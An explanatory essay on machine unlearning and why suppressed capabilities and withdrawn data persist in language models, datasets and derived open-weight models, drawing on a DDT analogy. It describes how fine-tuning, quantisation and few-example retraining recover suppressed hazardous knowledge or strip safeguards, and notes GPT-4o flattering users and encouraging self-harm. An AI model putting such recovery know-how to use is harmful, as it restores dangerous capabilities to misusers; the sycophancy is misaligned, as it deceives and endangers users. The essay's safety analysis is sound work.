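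To check for hidden knowledge, Roland and colleagues retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each forgotten subject. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning by entropy maximisation. But the *Deep Ignorance* experiment used far more data, 300 million tokens. Roland's team expects that an attacker with more data than they used could recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. They also don't know how instruction tuning would affect the separation between modules.

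SGTM and GRAM must be in place before pretraining starts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge within finished models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Their method, REX, has four steps.

1. Add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text uses much more than general text does.
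2. Continue training, so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones.
3. Delete the new experts.
4. Run a light version of RMU on what remains.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, with life-science material left out.

| Model | Original | RMU: before, after | REX: before, after |
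|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 44.1%, 78.3% | 32.4%, 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4%, 82.0% | 29.6%, 55.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 29.2%, 60.8% | 33.6%, 41.3% |

These models are much larger than those in the other experiments, and REX clearly did better than RMU. But the comparison favours REX, because Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb whatever the fine-tuning taught about biology. The result shows that a developer can keep improving a model without restoring much of the hazardous knowledge, but not what would happen if an outsider retrained the released version, which lacks those experts.

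REX also relies heavily on its last step, RMU. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6. More than two thirds of the drop therefore came from a method that retraining often reverses, which may be why fine-tuning brought the score back up to 55 percent. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge stays in the old experts and in parts of the model that their training never changes.

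### Copying only the wanted behaviour

If the company with the lock-picking model learned of the problem only after training, it would have to start again and label its entire training text to use a filter. Lee and colleagues, whose oracle-matching experiment found leftover capabilities in a model with perfect outputs, developed unlearn-and-distill, a way to start again that takes fewer resources.

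To remove a model's lock-picking skill, a company would first suppress it with an ordinary unlearning method. It would then train a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the unlearned model's predictions. The new model learns only from these predictions, so it should not learn a skill that the old model's weights still contain but that no longer shows in its predictions.

Lee and colleagues tested this on the same small models that had learned English and Korean, or several kinds of arithmetic. After distillation, the models relearned the lost skill much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The researchers labelled less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining text. They could distil on unlabelled text because the unlearned model's predictions for Korean passages contained almost nothing useful to copy.

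Anything the first step fails to suppress can pass to the new model. In the arithmetic test, entropy maximisation left the model with 80 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 percent on multiplication and division. RMU left it with 62 percent and 6.8 percent, and distilling from the RMU model gave less protection against relearning.

Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. This version is called UNDO, for unlearn-noise-distill-on-outputs. It sets the weights to

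θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, the result is a new random model. In between, most of the damage comes from shrinking the old weights. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.21.

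UNDO trains a damaged copy of the unlearned model to imitate the unlearned model until it is nearly as good at the wanted skills. More damage made relearning slower but the repair longer. For Korean, a damage level (α) of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power as the retraining. That is a moderate reduction, and the method's main attraction is that hardly any text needs a label.

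The results were weaker when UNDO was used to remove the hazardous subjects in WMDP from Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model. UNDO still slowed relearning, but the model's general-knowledge score fell by 4.88 percent, and some other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, because they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as the model was originally trained on. They had also set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. The old pattern of weights therefore remained, and some of the hazardous knowledge may have remained with it. A developer with the original data could damage the weights more and repair the model for longer, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

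### What small models can show about large ones

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Filtering worked better on larger models within the ranges tested, which reached 1.8 billion weights in Rathi and Radford's experiments and 5 billion in those of Roland and colleagues. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's ability in any subject comes mostly from general knowledge of language, which filtered text teaches just as well. A larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so it loses more when the subject is missing. SGTM's leakage also fell with size, but only in models with 8 to 64 million weights.

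The trend could reverse. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed pages might be enough to teach them something dangerous. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training text, which found that the number of examples needed to affect a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If missed pages work the same way, a larger training text would need a more accurate filter. Rathi and Radford also suggest that a very capable model might learn a missing subject from a few examples in its prompt.

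The subjects in the experiments were also unusually easy to separate. Korean and English use different scripts, whereas knowledge of how to make a particular virus more dangerous overlaps with ordinary medicine. Even on Wikipedia, the strict filter that removed biology thoroughly also removed much of the model's knowledge of medicine and chemistry. REX had a similar side effect. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15 percent of the general-knowledge questions but accounted for 57 to 75 percent of the drop in score.

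Some dangerous abilities may not come from a separate body of text that a developer could remove. Someone who understands operating systems and writes good code already has much of the skill needed to find security flaws, and a developer can't filter out programming from a model meant to write programs. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts found in few documents than for general tendencies such as writing abusive text. Filtering also gives developers less control over models that can work out more for themselves. *Open Technical Problems* lists as an unanswered question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from data that a filter has approved.

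## Where else do withdrawn data and capabilities survive?

Withdrawn data and capabilities survive in copies and in whatever people have built from those copies. If a company completely removed lock-picking skills from its model, anyone who had downloaded the model earlier would still have the old version, and some of those people might have trained new models from it. Similarly, DDT breaks down into DDE and DDD, so chemists measure all three to find out what remains of the pesticide.

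### Two withdrawn face datasets

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, traced two datasets that researchers used to build systems for recognising people. DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus. Its makers departed from the project's ethics rules by filming outdoors and publishing the recordings without protections. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of face photographs. The creators took both datasets offline in 2019 after critics objected to how the data had been collected and what others were doing with it.

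Peng and colleagues looked for surviving copies and read about a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or something made from it.

| What the researchers found after the withdrawals | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | No copy found | Still on two public archives |
| Derived datasets still available, with original images | 2 | 5 |
| GitHub repositories still offering models trained on the data | 0 | 20 |
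| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 73 | 54 |

Across all the citing papers, that scales up to roughly 370 uses of DukeMTMC and 275 of MS-Celeb-1M in 2020. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers kept finding derived datasets not on their list. But some papers from early 2020 may report experiments done before the withdrawal, so not every use was necessarily a decision to ignore it.

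Of the two datasets, researchers used the Duke one more, even though its original had not survived. Most used DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of pictures of individual people cropped from the Duke videos. In a blog post on the same project, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the team counted 135 papers that had used the Duke data since the takedown, at least 116 of which had used a derived dataset. A search for only the original DukeMTMC would have found little, much as a test for DDT alone would have missed the contamination in many of New Brunswick's trout.

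Developers can use models trained on MS-Celeb-1M to recognise faces, or as a starting point for other systems, without having the dataset. Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 repositories that Peng and colleagues found offered their models under licences that permit commercial use. Some developers said in online discussions that nearly everyone assumes a dataset's licence doesn't apply to models trained on it, though the researchers acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal.

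Poor communication probably made matters worse for withdrawn datasets, whereas farmers in 1972 knew which uses of DDT had become illegal. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly, but the dataset's official page just stopped loading. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that there is still no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset, and cites a study in which three of six prominent withdrawals came with no reason.

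*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, and compares this with 21 in earlier research. This suggests a decline, but the searches may not be comparable. The researchers' search on GitHub found only tools for cleaning the dataset, so they switched to Google. If the earlier figure is the 21 repositories of trained models that Peng and colleagues found, the two counts may also cover different kinds of project.

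### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The nonprofit research organisation LAION published it, and developers used it to train image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, that some links led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list and urged anyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

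LAION published a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), child-protection organisations supplied digital fingerprints of known illegal images so that LAION could find matches without opening the images. It removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million. LAION considers this an upper limit on the number of known illegal images in the list, because many of the links probably no longer worked.

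People can also use the revised list to clean old copies by comparing the two versions and deleting everything missing from the new one. LAION had removed tens of millions of other links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few led to illegal images. Old copies get cleaned only if the people who hold them choose to do this.

A list of image links partly decays by itself, since a link is useless once its image is gone. But copies already downloaded remain when the link breaks, and a model trained on them doesn't change when LAION revises the list. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that the makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B, although the dataset's creators had advised against using it for finished products without careful checks.

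Thiel praised the clean-up but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" themselves, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before LAION released its new list, the company Runway removed an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Runway described this as a planned retirement of models it no longer maintained. Users have since uploaded copies to the same site, with labels such as "archival re-upload" and "mirror". Fortune (2023) had already reported that an older version of Stable Diffusion was built into other applications and tools, and removing one web page would not affect those.

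It has also become harder to tell which newer models used the data. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes LAION-Aesthetics, a set of images that a scoring model rated as attractive, as widely used to train image generators. Stability AI said that early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION's datasets. For a 2024 version, it mentioned only synthetic data and filtered public data. An outsider can't tell from that description whether any of LAION-5B was included.

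### Open weights and their descendants

A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers by switching it off. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), a study of the models named in medical research papers, treats open-weight models as having no retirement date. Their continued availability lets scientists repeat an old experiment with exactly the same model, but it also means a developer can't undo the release after discovering a dangerous capability in the weights.

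Released model weights can survive withdrawal because they are an ordinary file. The file runs without an internet connection or the developer's permission, and the developer usually has no record of who has it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it.

A site such as Hugging Face can search for exact copies of a withdrawn file by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, so this method doesn't find a model that has been trained a little further or stored at lower precision. It also can't find copies on private computers.

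*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) calls a model derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained them further, quantised them (rounded them to fewer digits) or merged them with other weights. Using the same design or code is not enough. Such a model inherits its parent's knowledge unless the process destroys it.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used records from Hugging Face to draw family trees for its 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 146 derived models over five generations. Eighteen come directly from Granite 3.1, of which five are fine-tuned versions and 13 are quantised. The other 128 all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions. If IBM deleted Granite 3.1, the 146 derived models would still be there.

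Granite's family tree is one of the smaller ones illustrated in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026). The paper counts about 3.02 million recorded links between parent and derived models in a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face. There are more links than models partly because a merged model has more than one parent. The count excludes unrecorded links.

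Zhang and colleagues found that quantisation can bring back unlearned text, which makes the many quantised versions a particular problem for unlearning. People quantise models routinely, so if a developer released a model after a fragile kind of unlearning, somebody might restore the missing material without knowing it had been removed.

Warnings may also get lost as developers build new models from existing ones. Laufer and colleagues found that model documentation tends to get shorter and more generic from parent to derived model, and that licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes contrary to the terms of the original. A developer's warning against a particular use may be missing from the page of a model three generations later.

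Downloads give some idea of how widely the most popular models have been copied. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) counted 942 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and 476 million of Meta's Llama models up to March 2026. The number of surviving copies could be lower or higher, because automated systems may download the same model repeatedly and a company may download it once and run it on thousands of machines.

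The report also shows how a model can fall out of use in one place and persist in another. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, Llama handled 37.4 percent of the text that open models processed in January 2025. A year later its recorded share was zero, which means that no Llama model was among the month's ten most used. Yet in February 2026, 11 percent of new derived models on Hugging Face were still built from Llama.

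DDT becomes more dilute as it spreads around the world, but every copy of a model contains everything the original did. It is less clear how much of a particular capability survives in derived models. Earlier experiments found that ordinary fine-tuning leaves most knowledge in place, but a family tree records only where a model's weights came from. Somebody would have to test a fifth-generation Granite model to find out whether it still had some skill of the original.

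### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass traits to another model through its outputs. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. They can filter unwanted material out of the teacher's text, but experiments in 2025 by Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that the student can still pick up the teacher's traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their procedure.

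1. Give a language model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats". This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
3. Train a student on the numbers. They contain no mention of cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes answered that it was the cat, and some of its other replies were full of cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Another team found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. Transmission generally failed when the teacher and student had different base models.

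Some simple mathematics explains why the shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the fondness for cats. For any input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. Here J is a table of how much each part of the output changes when each weight changes. If the student is trained to reduce the square of this difference, its first training step is

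step = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. To find out whether this step moves the student towards the teacher's weights, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · step = η‖JΔ‖²

Because a square can't be negative, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever x is about, and usually moves it somewhat closer. Training on a list of numbers can therefore move the student towards all of Δ, including the part about cats.

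If the student starts from different weights, its table J is different, and the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is no longer JΔ, because the two models differ in many other ways. The student can still learn to continue the numbers in the same way, but learning this does not push its weights in the direction that produces a fondness for cats.

This is why subliminal learning is compatible with the success of unlearn-and-distill. Lee and colleagues trained the new model from random weights, so it shared no starting point with the unlearned model it copied, and it mostly didn't learn the suppressed skill. UNDO instead starts from a damaged copy of the old weights. At its mildest settings, the copy is still close to the original, so hidden traits might pass more easily, although the experiments didn't test this.

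The derivation covers one small training step towards the teacher's exact outputs. Real training takes many steps, and the student usually gets only words sampled from those outputs. The 2026 follow-up attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. That paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If that explanation is right, the risk is lower when developers retrain all of a student's weights. But LoRA can't fully explain the effect, since the 2025 work found a related one in a small classifier of handwritten digits trained without LoRA.

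In these experiments, models mostly passed on preferences and general tendencies, which take very little information to specify, far less than a novel. The results are therefore no evidence that lists of numbers could carry a whole novel, or a course in picking locks, from one model to another. They matter most when a company withdraws a model because of a bad tendency and then trains its replacement on text the old model wrote. If both models come from the same pretrained weights, that text could pass on the tendency even if it looks harmless.

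### The right to erasure and orders to delete models

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company processed it unlawfully or when they withdraw their consent. A company that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing it about the erasure request. This duty addresses copies held by others, but it requires only notice, and a recipient may already have trained a model on the data.

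It is harder to say how much a developer must do to the model itself. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, whereas suppressing outputs may be enough for harmful knowledge. They classify unlearning methods by their aim, with gradient ascent meant to remove knowledge and RMU to suppress it. But they cite evidence that methods meant for removal often only suppress, so a company can't meet a legal duty to remove data just by choosing one of those methods.

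The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous. Some developers had argued that a finished model contains no personal data. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anybody could extract people's data from it directly or obtain the data through queries, taking into account all the means reasonably likely to be used.

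This standard is more practical than Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, which requires that the weights contain no information about the forgotten fact. It is also stricter than a test of ordinary outputs. Much depends on which means of recovery count as reasonably likely. Retraining an open-weight model takes only a few hours on a rented processor, so a regulator would probably count it. Retraining may not be realistic if outsiders can only send the model questions, unless the company also sells a fine-tuning service like those Liu and colleagues used to recover long passages of copyrighted books.

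The Board says that if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, authorities can order corrective measures, up to erasing the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained similar orders. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built with its users' pictures. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms developed from data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its face-recognition system and algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

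Deleting a model is the closest equivalent to incinerating DDT. It is certain to remove the unwanted data from that file, and nobody has to work out where in the weights the data was, but it also destroys everything else the model learned. That may be acceptable for a face recogniser in a photo app, but the developer of a large language model would lose a very expensive training run because of what might be a tiny part of its data.

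A deletion order, like an incinerator for old DDT stocks, works only on what somebody has collected. The FTC could order Everalbum to delete its models because Everalbum had them. An order to IBM to delete Granite 3.1 would not by itself bind the many developers who have made versions of it, and an authority would first have to find them.

### Court rulings on copies in weights

In November 2025, courts in Britain and Germany reached opposite conclusions on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work.

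In the British case, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main complaint during the trial because, as Tobitt (2025) reports, it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK. Getty still claimed that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this claim. According to Adde (2026), it found on the evidence that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs.

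That finding is weaker evidence about what models contain than it sounds. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty had not claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. Getty had argued that a model could be an infringing copy without storing any copies, because making the model had involved copying. The two sides therefore had no reason to dispute whether anyone could recover a particular photograph from the weights.

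The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". In the National Archives' transcript of *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge calls the point "both novel and important" and accepts that reasonable lawyers may differ on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Even a win for Getty on this point would not establish that the pictures are in the weights.

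In the German case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics almost unchanged in response to simple prompts. The Munich regional court concluded that the lyrics were in the models' weights, and that storing them there was a reproduction under copyright law. The ruling was open to appeal.

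The same court ruled the same way in July 2026, in a case over six songs that GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reported that Suno lost on most points. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court treated memorisation in the model as an infringement separate from the copying during training and from the songs that the software produced. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail.

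The British and German findings could both be factually correct, since a model may contain some works and not others, as Liu and colleagues' results for books suggest. The courts in Munich had evidence of outputs that closely matched the originals, while nobody claimed before the High Court that the model stored the works.

Suppression may be enough where liability depends only on a model's outputs. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models reproduce news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A developer could respond by training the model not to reproduce them. Under the Munich court's approach, a model that no longer reproduces a song might still contain an unlawful copy of it. But GEMA had obtained the lyrics from OpenAI's models with simple prompts, so it is less clear how the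 court would treat a model that refuses every such prompt and produces the song only after someone has retrained it.

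## Does a leftover matter if it is small or hard to reach?

A leftover matters only if it can reach somebody and do harm. DDT is still in soil and sediment, but far less of it reaches people and wildlife than in the 1960s. ATSDR has collected measurements of the decline. The table's last column assumes a steady rate of decline over each period.

| Where | Period | Decline in DDT | Time to halve |
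|---|---|---|---|
| A silt loam soil | 1960–1980 | 70% | 11.5 years |
| Lake sediment | 1965–1994 | 93% | 7.6 years |
| US food, all classes | 1965–1975 | 86% | 3.5 years |
| Sea lions | 1970–1992 | 99% (a hundredfold) | 3.3 years |

DDT levels fell faster in food and sea lions than in the soil and sediment that store it. Levels in food probably fell quickly because farmers stopped spraying crops, even though their fields still contained DDT. The 1972 ban can't explain the whole decline, since every period in the table begins before it. American farmers had already cut their use from 27 million pounds in 1966 to 14 million in 1971.

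### Bald eagles

DDE disrupts how female bald eagles use calcium, so they lay thin-shelled eggs that break during incubation. In 1963 the Audubon Society estimated that 487 pairs were nesting in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. By 2007 there were 9,789, according to *Removing the Bald Eagle in the Lower 48 States* (2007), the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service rule that took the species off the list of threatened wildlife. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *America's Bald Eagle Population Continues to Soar* (2021) lists 417 known pairs in 1963 and a later total of more than 71,400.

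Better counting may explain some of this growth. In Minnesota in 2005, surveyors found eagles at 872 known nest sites, but adding randomly chosen plots to the survey raised the estimate to 1,312 pairs. An undercount of that size could not explain a twentyfold increase.

The ban on DDT was one of several measures that helped eagles recover. Hunting and poisoned bait had been killing eagles long before DDT existed, and federal law now prohibits both. The U.S. Department of the Interior also credits captive breeding, reintroductions, land purchases and the protection of nest sites. In 1976, regulators cancelled most uses of several other persistent pesticides.

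The number of young that eagles raise is a better measure of the ban's effect than the number of pairs, because DDE acts on eggs. *Ban of DDT and subsequent recovery of Reproduction in bald eagles* reports that eagles in northwestern Ontario raised 1.26 young per breeding area in 1966, 0.46 in 1974 and 1.12 in 1981. Reproduction was lower when unhatched eggs contained more DDE.

Protecting nests from people helps too, but apparently much less. Cruz, Windels and colleagues (2018), in *Managing individual nests promotes population recovery of a top predator*, studied Voyageurs National Park in Minnesota, just across the border from Ontario. Since 1991, managers there have set up buffer zones of 200 and 400 metres around nests at risk of disturbance. Cruz and colleagues estimate that the buffers raised productivity by 13 percent, whereas the Ontario eagles' output more than doubled between 1974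 and 1981. The buffers also increased breeding pairs by 37 percent. The park had fewer than 10 pairs in the late 1970s and 48 in 2016. Even without the buffers, it might have had about 35 in 2016 (48/1.37).

Recovery took much longer on the Channel Islands off southern California, which are close to the DDT waste on the sea floor. Eagles had disappeared from the islands by the 1950s, and biologists began bringing them back in 1980. Sharpe and Garcelon (2005) reported that eagles on Santa Catalina Island still couldn't breed without human help, thirty years after the ban. DDE in eggs that failed to hatch had fallen significantly in only one of five territories since 1989. Two chicks hatched there unaided in 2007, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Two Bald Eagle Chicks Hatch Unaided on Catalina Island* (2007). KCLU's *Researchers say the bald eagle population is making a comeback*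 (July 2026) reported 23 breeding pairs and at least 23 fledglings across the islands.

The 2007 rule accurately called the remaining effects of DDT "highly localized" and negligible for the national eagle population, but a pair on Santa Catalina could still lose every egg.

### Presence and exposure

Finding a residue does not show how much harm it does. Colomer-Vidal, Muñoz-Arnanz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances and organochlorine pesticides*, found DDE in all 20 great tit eggs tested for it around Padua, Italy, and traced it to DDT used long ago. Eggs from a wetland that collects farm runoff typically contained about five times as much as eggs from woodland. But the researchers collected only abandoned or unhatched eggs, so they couldn't tell whether DDE made hatching less likely.

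Health assessors judge whether a pollutant could affect people by looking for a path from the pollutant to a person. ATSDR's *Exposure Pathway Categories* lists five elements in this path: a source, movement through the environment, a place where people come into contact with the pollutant, a way into the body, and people who could be exposed. If any of these is missing, nobody is exposed.

In an ATSDR example, solvent has leaked into a town's groundwater and reached three private wells. When the residents switch to public water, their exposure through drinking water ends, although the solvent is still underground. Assessors can rule out an exposure pathway only if its missing element is very likely to stay missing. It could return if somebody builds a playground on contaminated soil, or drills a new well where no rule forbids it.

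For a language model, the source is a capability still in the weights. To do harm with it, someone has to elicit it, by finding the right prompt or retraining the model, and then use the output. Suppression blocks the easiest way to elicit it. How long the block lasts depends largely on who can change the model.

### Hosted models

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so customers who can only send it text and receive replies can't retrain it. To use a suppressed skill, they have to search for a prompt that gets past the refusals, while the developer can monitor their attempts, block suspicious replies and close their accounts.

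The company can also respond to problems it discovers late. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recounts that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Suppression can therefore protect well in a hosted model, much like moving a town to a clean water supply, but this depends on the monitoring working and on nobody stealing the weights.

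Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. This training can still undo refusals, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that it can't undo safeguards outside the model, such as a separate program that checks replies, limits on each account, or the company's power to suspend a customer. Suppression alone gives little protection here, because a customer can recover the suppressed capability with a training run, and the company has to pay for checks that would catch the result.

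Those checks work only if they detect the unwanted material. A program that looks for weapons instructions would not normally stop a page of a novel. Liu and colleagues recovered their long book passages through services of this kind.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the safeguards outside the model and retrain it in private. Suppression still protects people who use the model as released, and it may deter anyone with little skill or patience. Suppression can also wear off by accident, because fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

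Recovery often takes little data, time or money. The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples reversed techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. *Open Technical Problems* estimates that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of retraining, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

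Most people who want the recovered skill don't even have to pay to recover it themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist. The original developer pays nothing for the recovery and can't reverse it, so any harm falls on other people. The largest open-weight models are a partial exception, because retraining and running them takes expensive hardware.

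Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do after fine-tuning. A capability that would be acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one. They also suggest releasing models in stages, to find problems while the developer can still act on them. Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped write the framework, first let selected security partners test its model GLM-5.3, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights last.

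### How hard should recovery be?

For a dangerous skill, the relevant comparison is with other ways of getting it. Let R be the lowest cost of recovering the skill from a model, and E the lowest cost of acquiring it elsewhere, including the value of the person's time. The leftover then saves that person

max(0, E − R)

Suppose a lock-picking course costs $200. If someone can restore an unlearned model's lock-picking skill for $50, the leftover saves them $150. If restoring it costs $300, the leftover gives them no advantage, because the course costs less.

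Whether recovery is cheaper than the alternatives is a separate question from how much relearning effort is saved. Suppose teaching an oracle model to pick locks would cost $3,000, and a model that has unlearned the skill can relearn it for $300. The savings are 90 percent and most of the skill is still in the weights, but recovering it is no use to anyone who can take a $200 course. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists a "suppressed but recoverable skill" as the typical failure of unlearning for safety. By the cost test, such a skill is a failure only if recovering it is cheaper than the alternatives.

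The cost test is difficult to apply because E is hard to measure and changes over time. Tse and colleagues say that most safety evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a skill that is scarce today may soon be easy to get. Developers could also misuse the test. If each one justifies a slightly more capable release by comparing it with the previous one, every step looks small while the total risk grows. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

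Privacy calls for a stricter standard. If outsiders can't find a patient's diagnosis anywhere else, E is effectively infinite, and any practical way of recovering it from a model does harm. A low average leak rate doesn't reduce the harm to the people affected. If a model contains the diagnoses of a million patients and reveals one, the rate is 0.0001 percent, but that patient has completely lost the privacy of their diagnosis. Similarly, eagles' eggs on Santa Catalina broke even when eagles elsewhere were doing well.

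A recoverable copy of a copyrighted book gives most readers little they couldn't already get, since they can buy *The Hunger Games* for less than it would cost to retrain a model to recite it. The publisher may still object to an unauthorised copy. A single long passage may be enough to support a claim, depending on how courts treat copies stored in a model's weights.

These differences make it risky to use one word for every aim. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable creates confusion about how much unlearning can help a company comply with the law. *Position* doesn't count suppression as unlearning but still describes it as worth pursuing for safety and product rules. Ren and colleagues call suppression the more pragmatic choice when developers can't guarantee complete erasure. That advice is reasonable for a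 dangerous skill, but less so for personal data.

### Copies don't get weaker

Mixing a kilogram of DDT evenly into a thousand times as much soil reduces its concentration to about a thousandth. Food chains can concentrate the DDT again without increasing the total amount. If one person restores a model's lost skill and publishes the new weights, every download contains the whole skill.

A high cost of recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because in practice one person or group pays it and others can download the result. If retraining a model costs $10,000 and 20,000 people download it, the cost comes to 50 cents per person. A safeguard that would stop 999 out of 1,000 attackers may therefore fail completely if the remaining one shares the retrained model.

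The objection is weaker when acquiring the skill elsewhere takes as little effort as recovering it. Somebody could then build an equally capable model without the leftover and publish that instead. Copying reduces the effort of both routes, so a leftover that gives no advantage to the first person who recovers it gives little to those who download copies. But if recovery takes much less effort than starting elsewhere, even a fairly large amount of work may be poor protection, because only one person has to be willing to do it.

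Hosting limits the copying of skills better than the copying of secrets. If a customer restores a dangerous skill through a fine-tuning service, the retrained model stays on the company's computers, and the company can delete it. The customer may have saved some of its answers but then can't ask it new questions. A secret such as a diagnosis is only a few words long, and deleting the model doesn't make it private again once the customer has read it.

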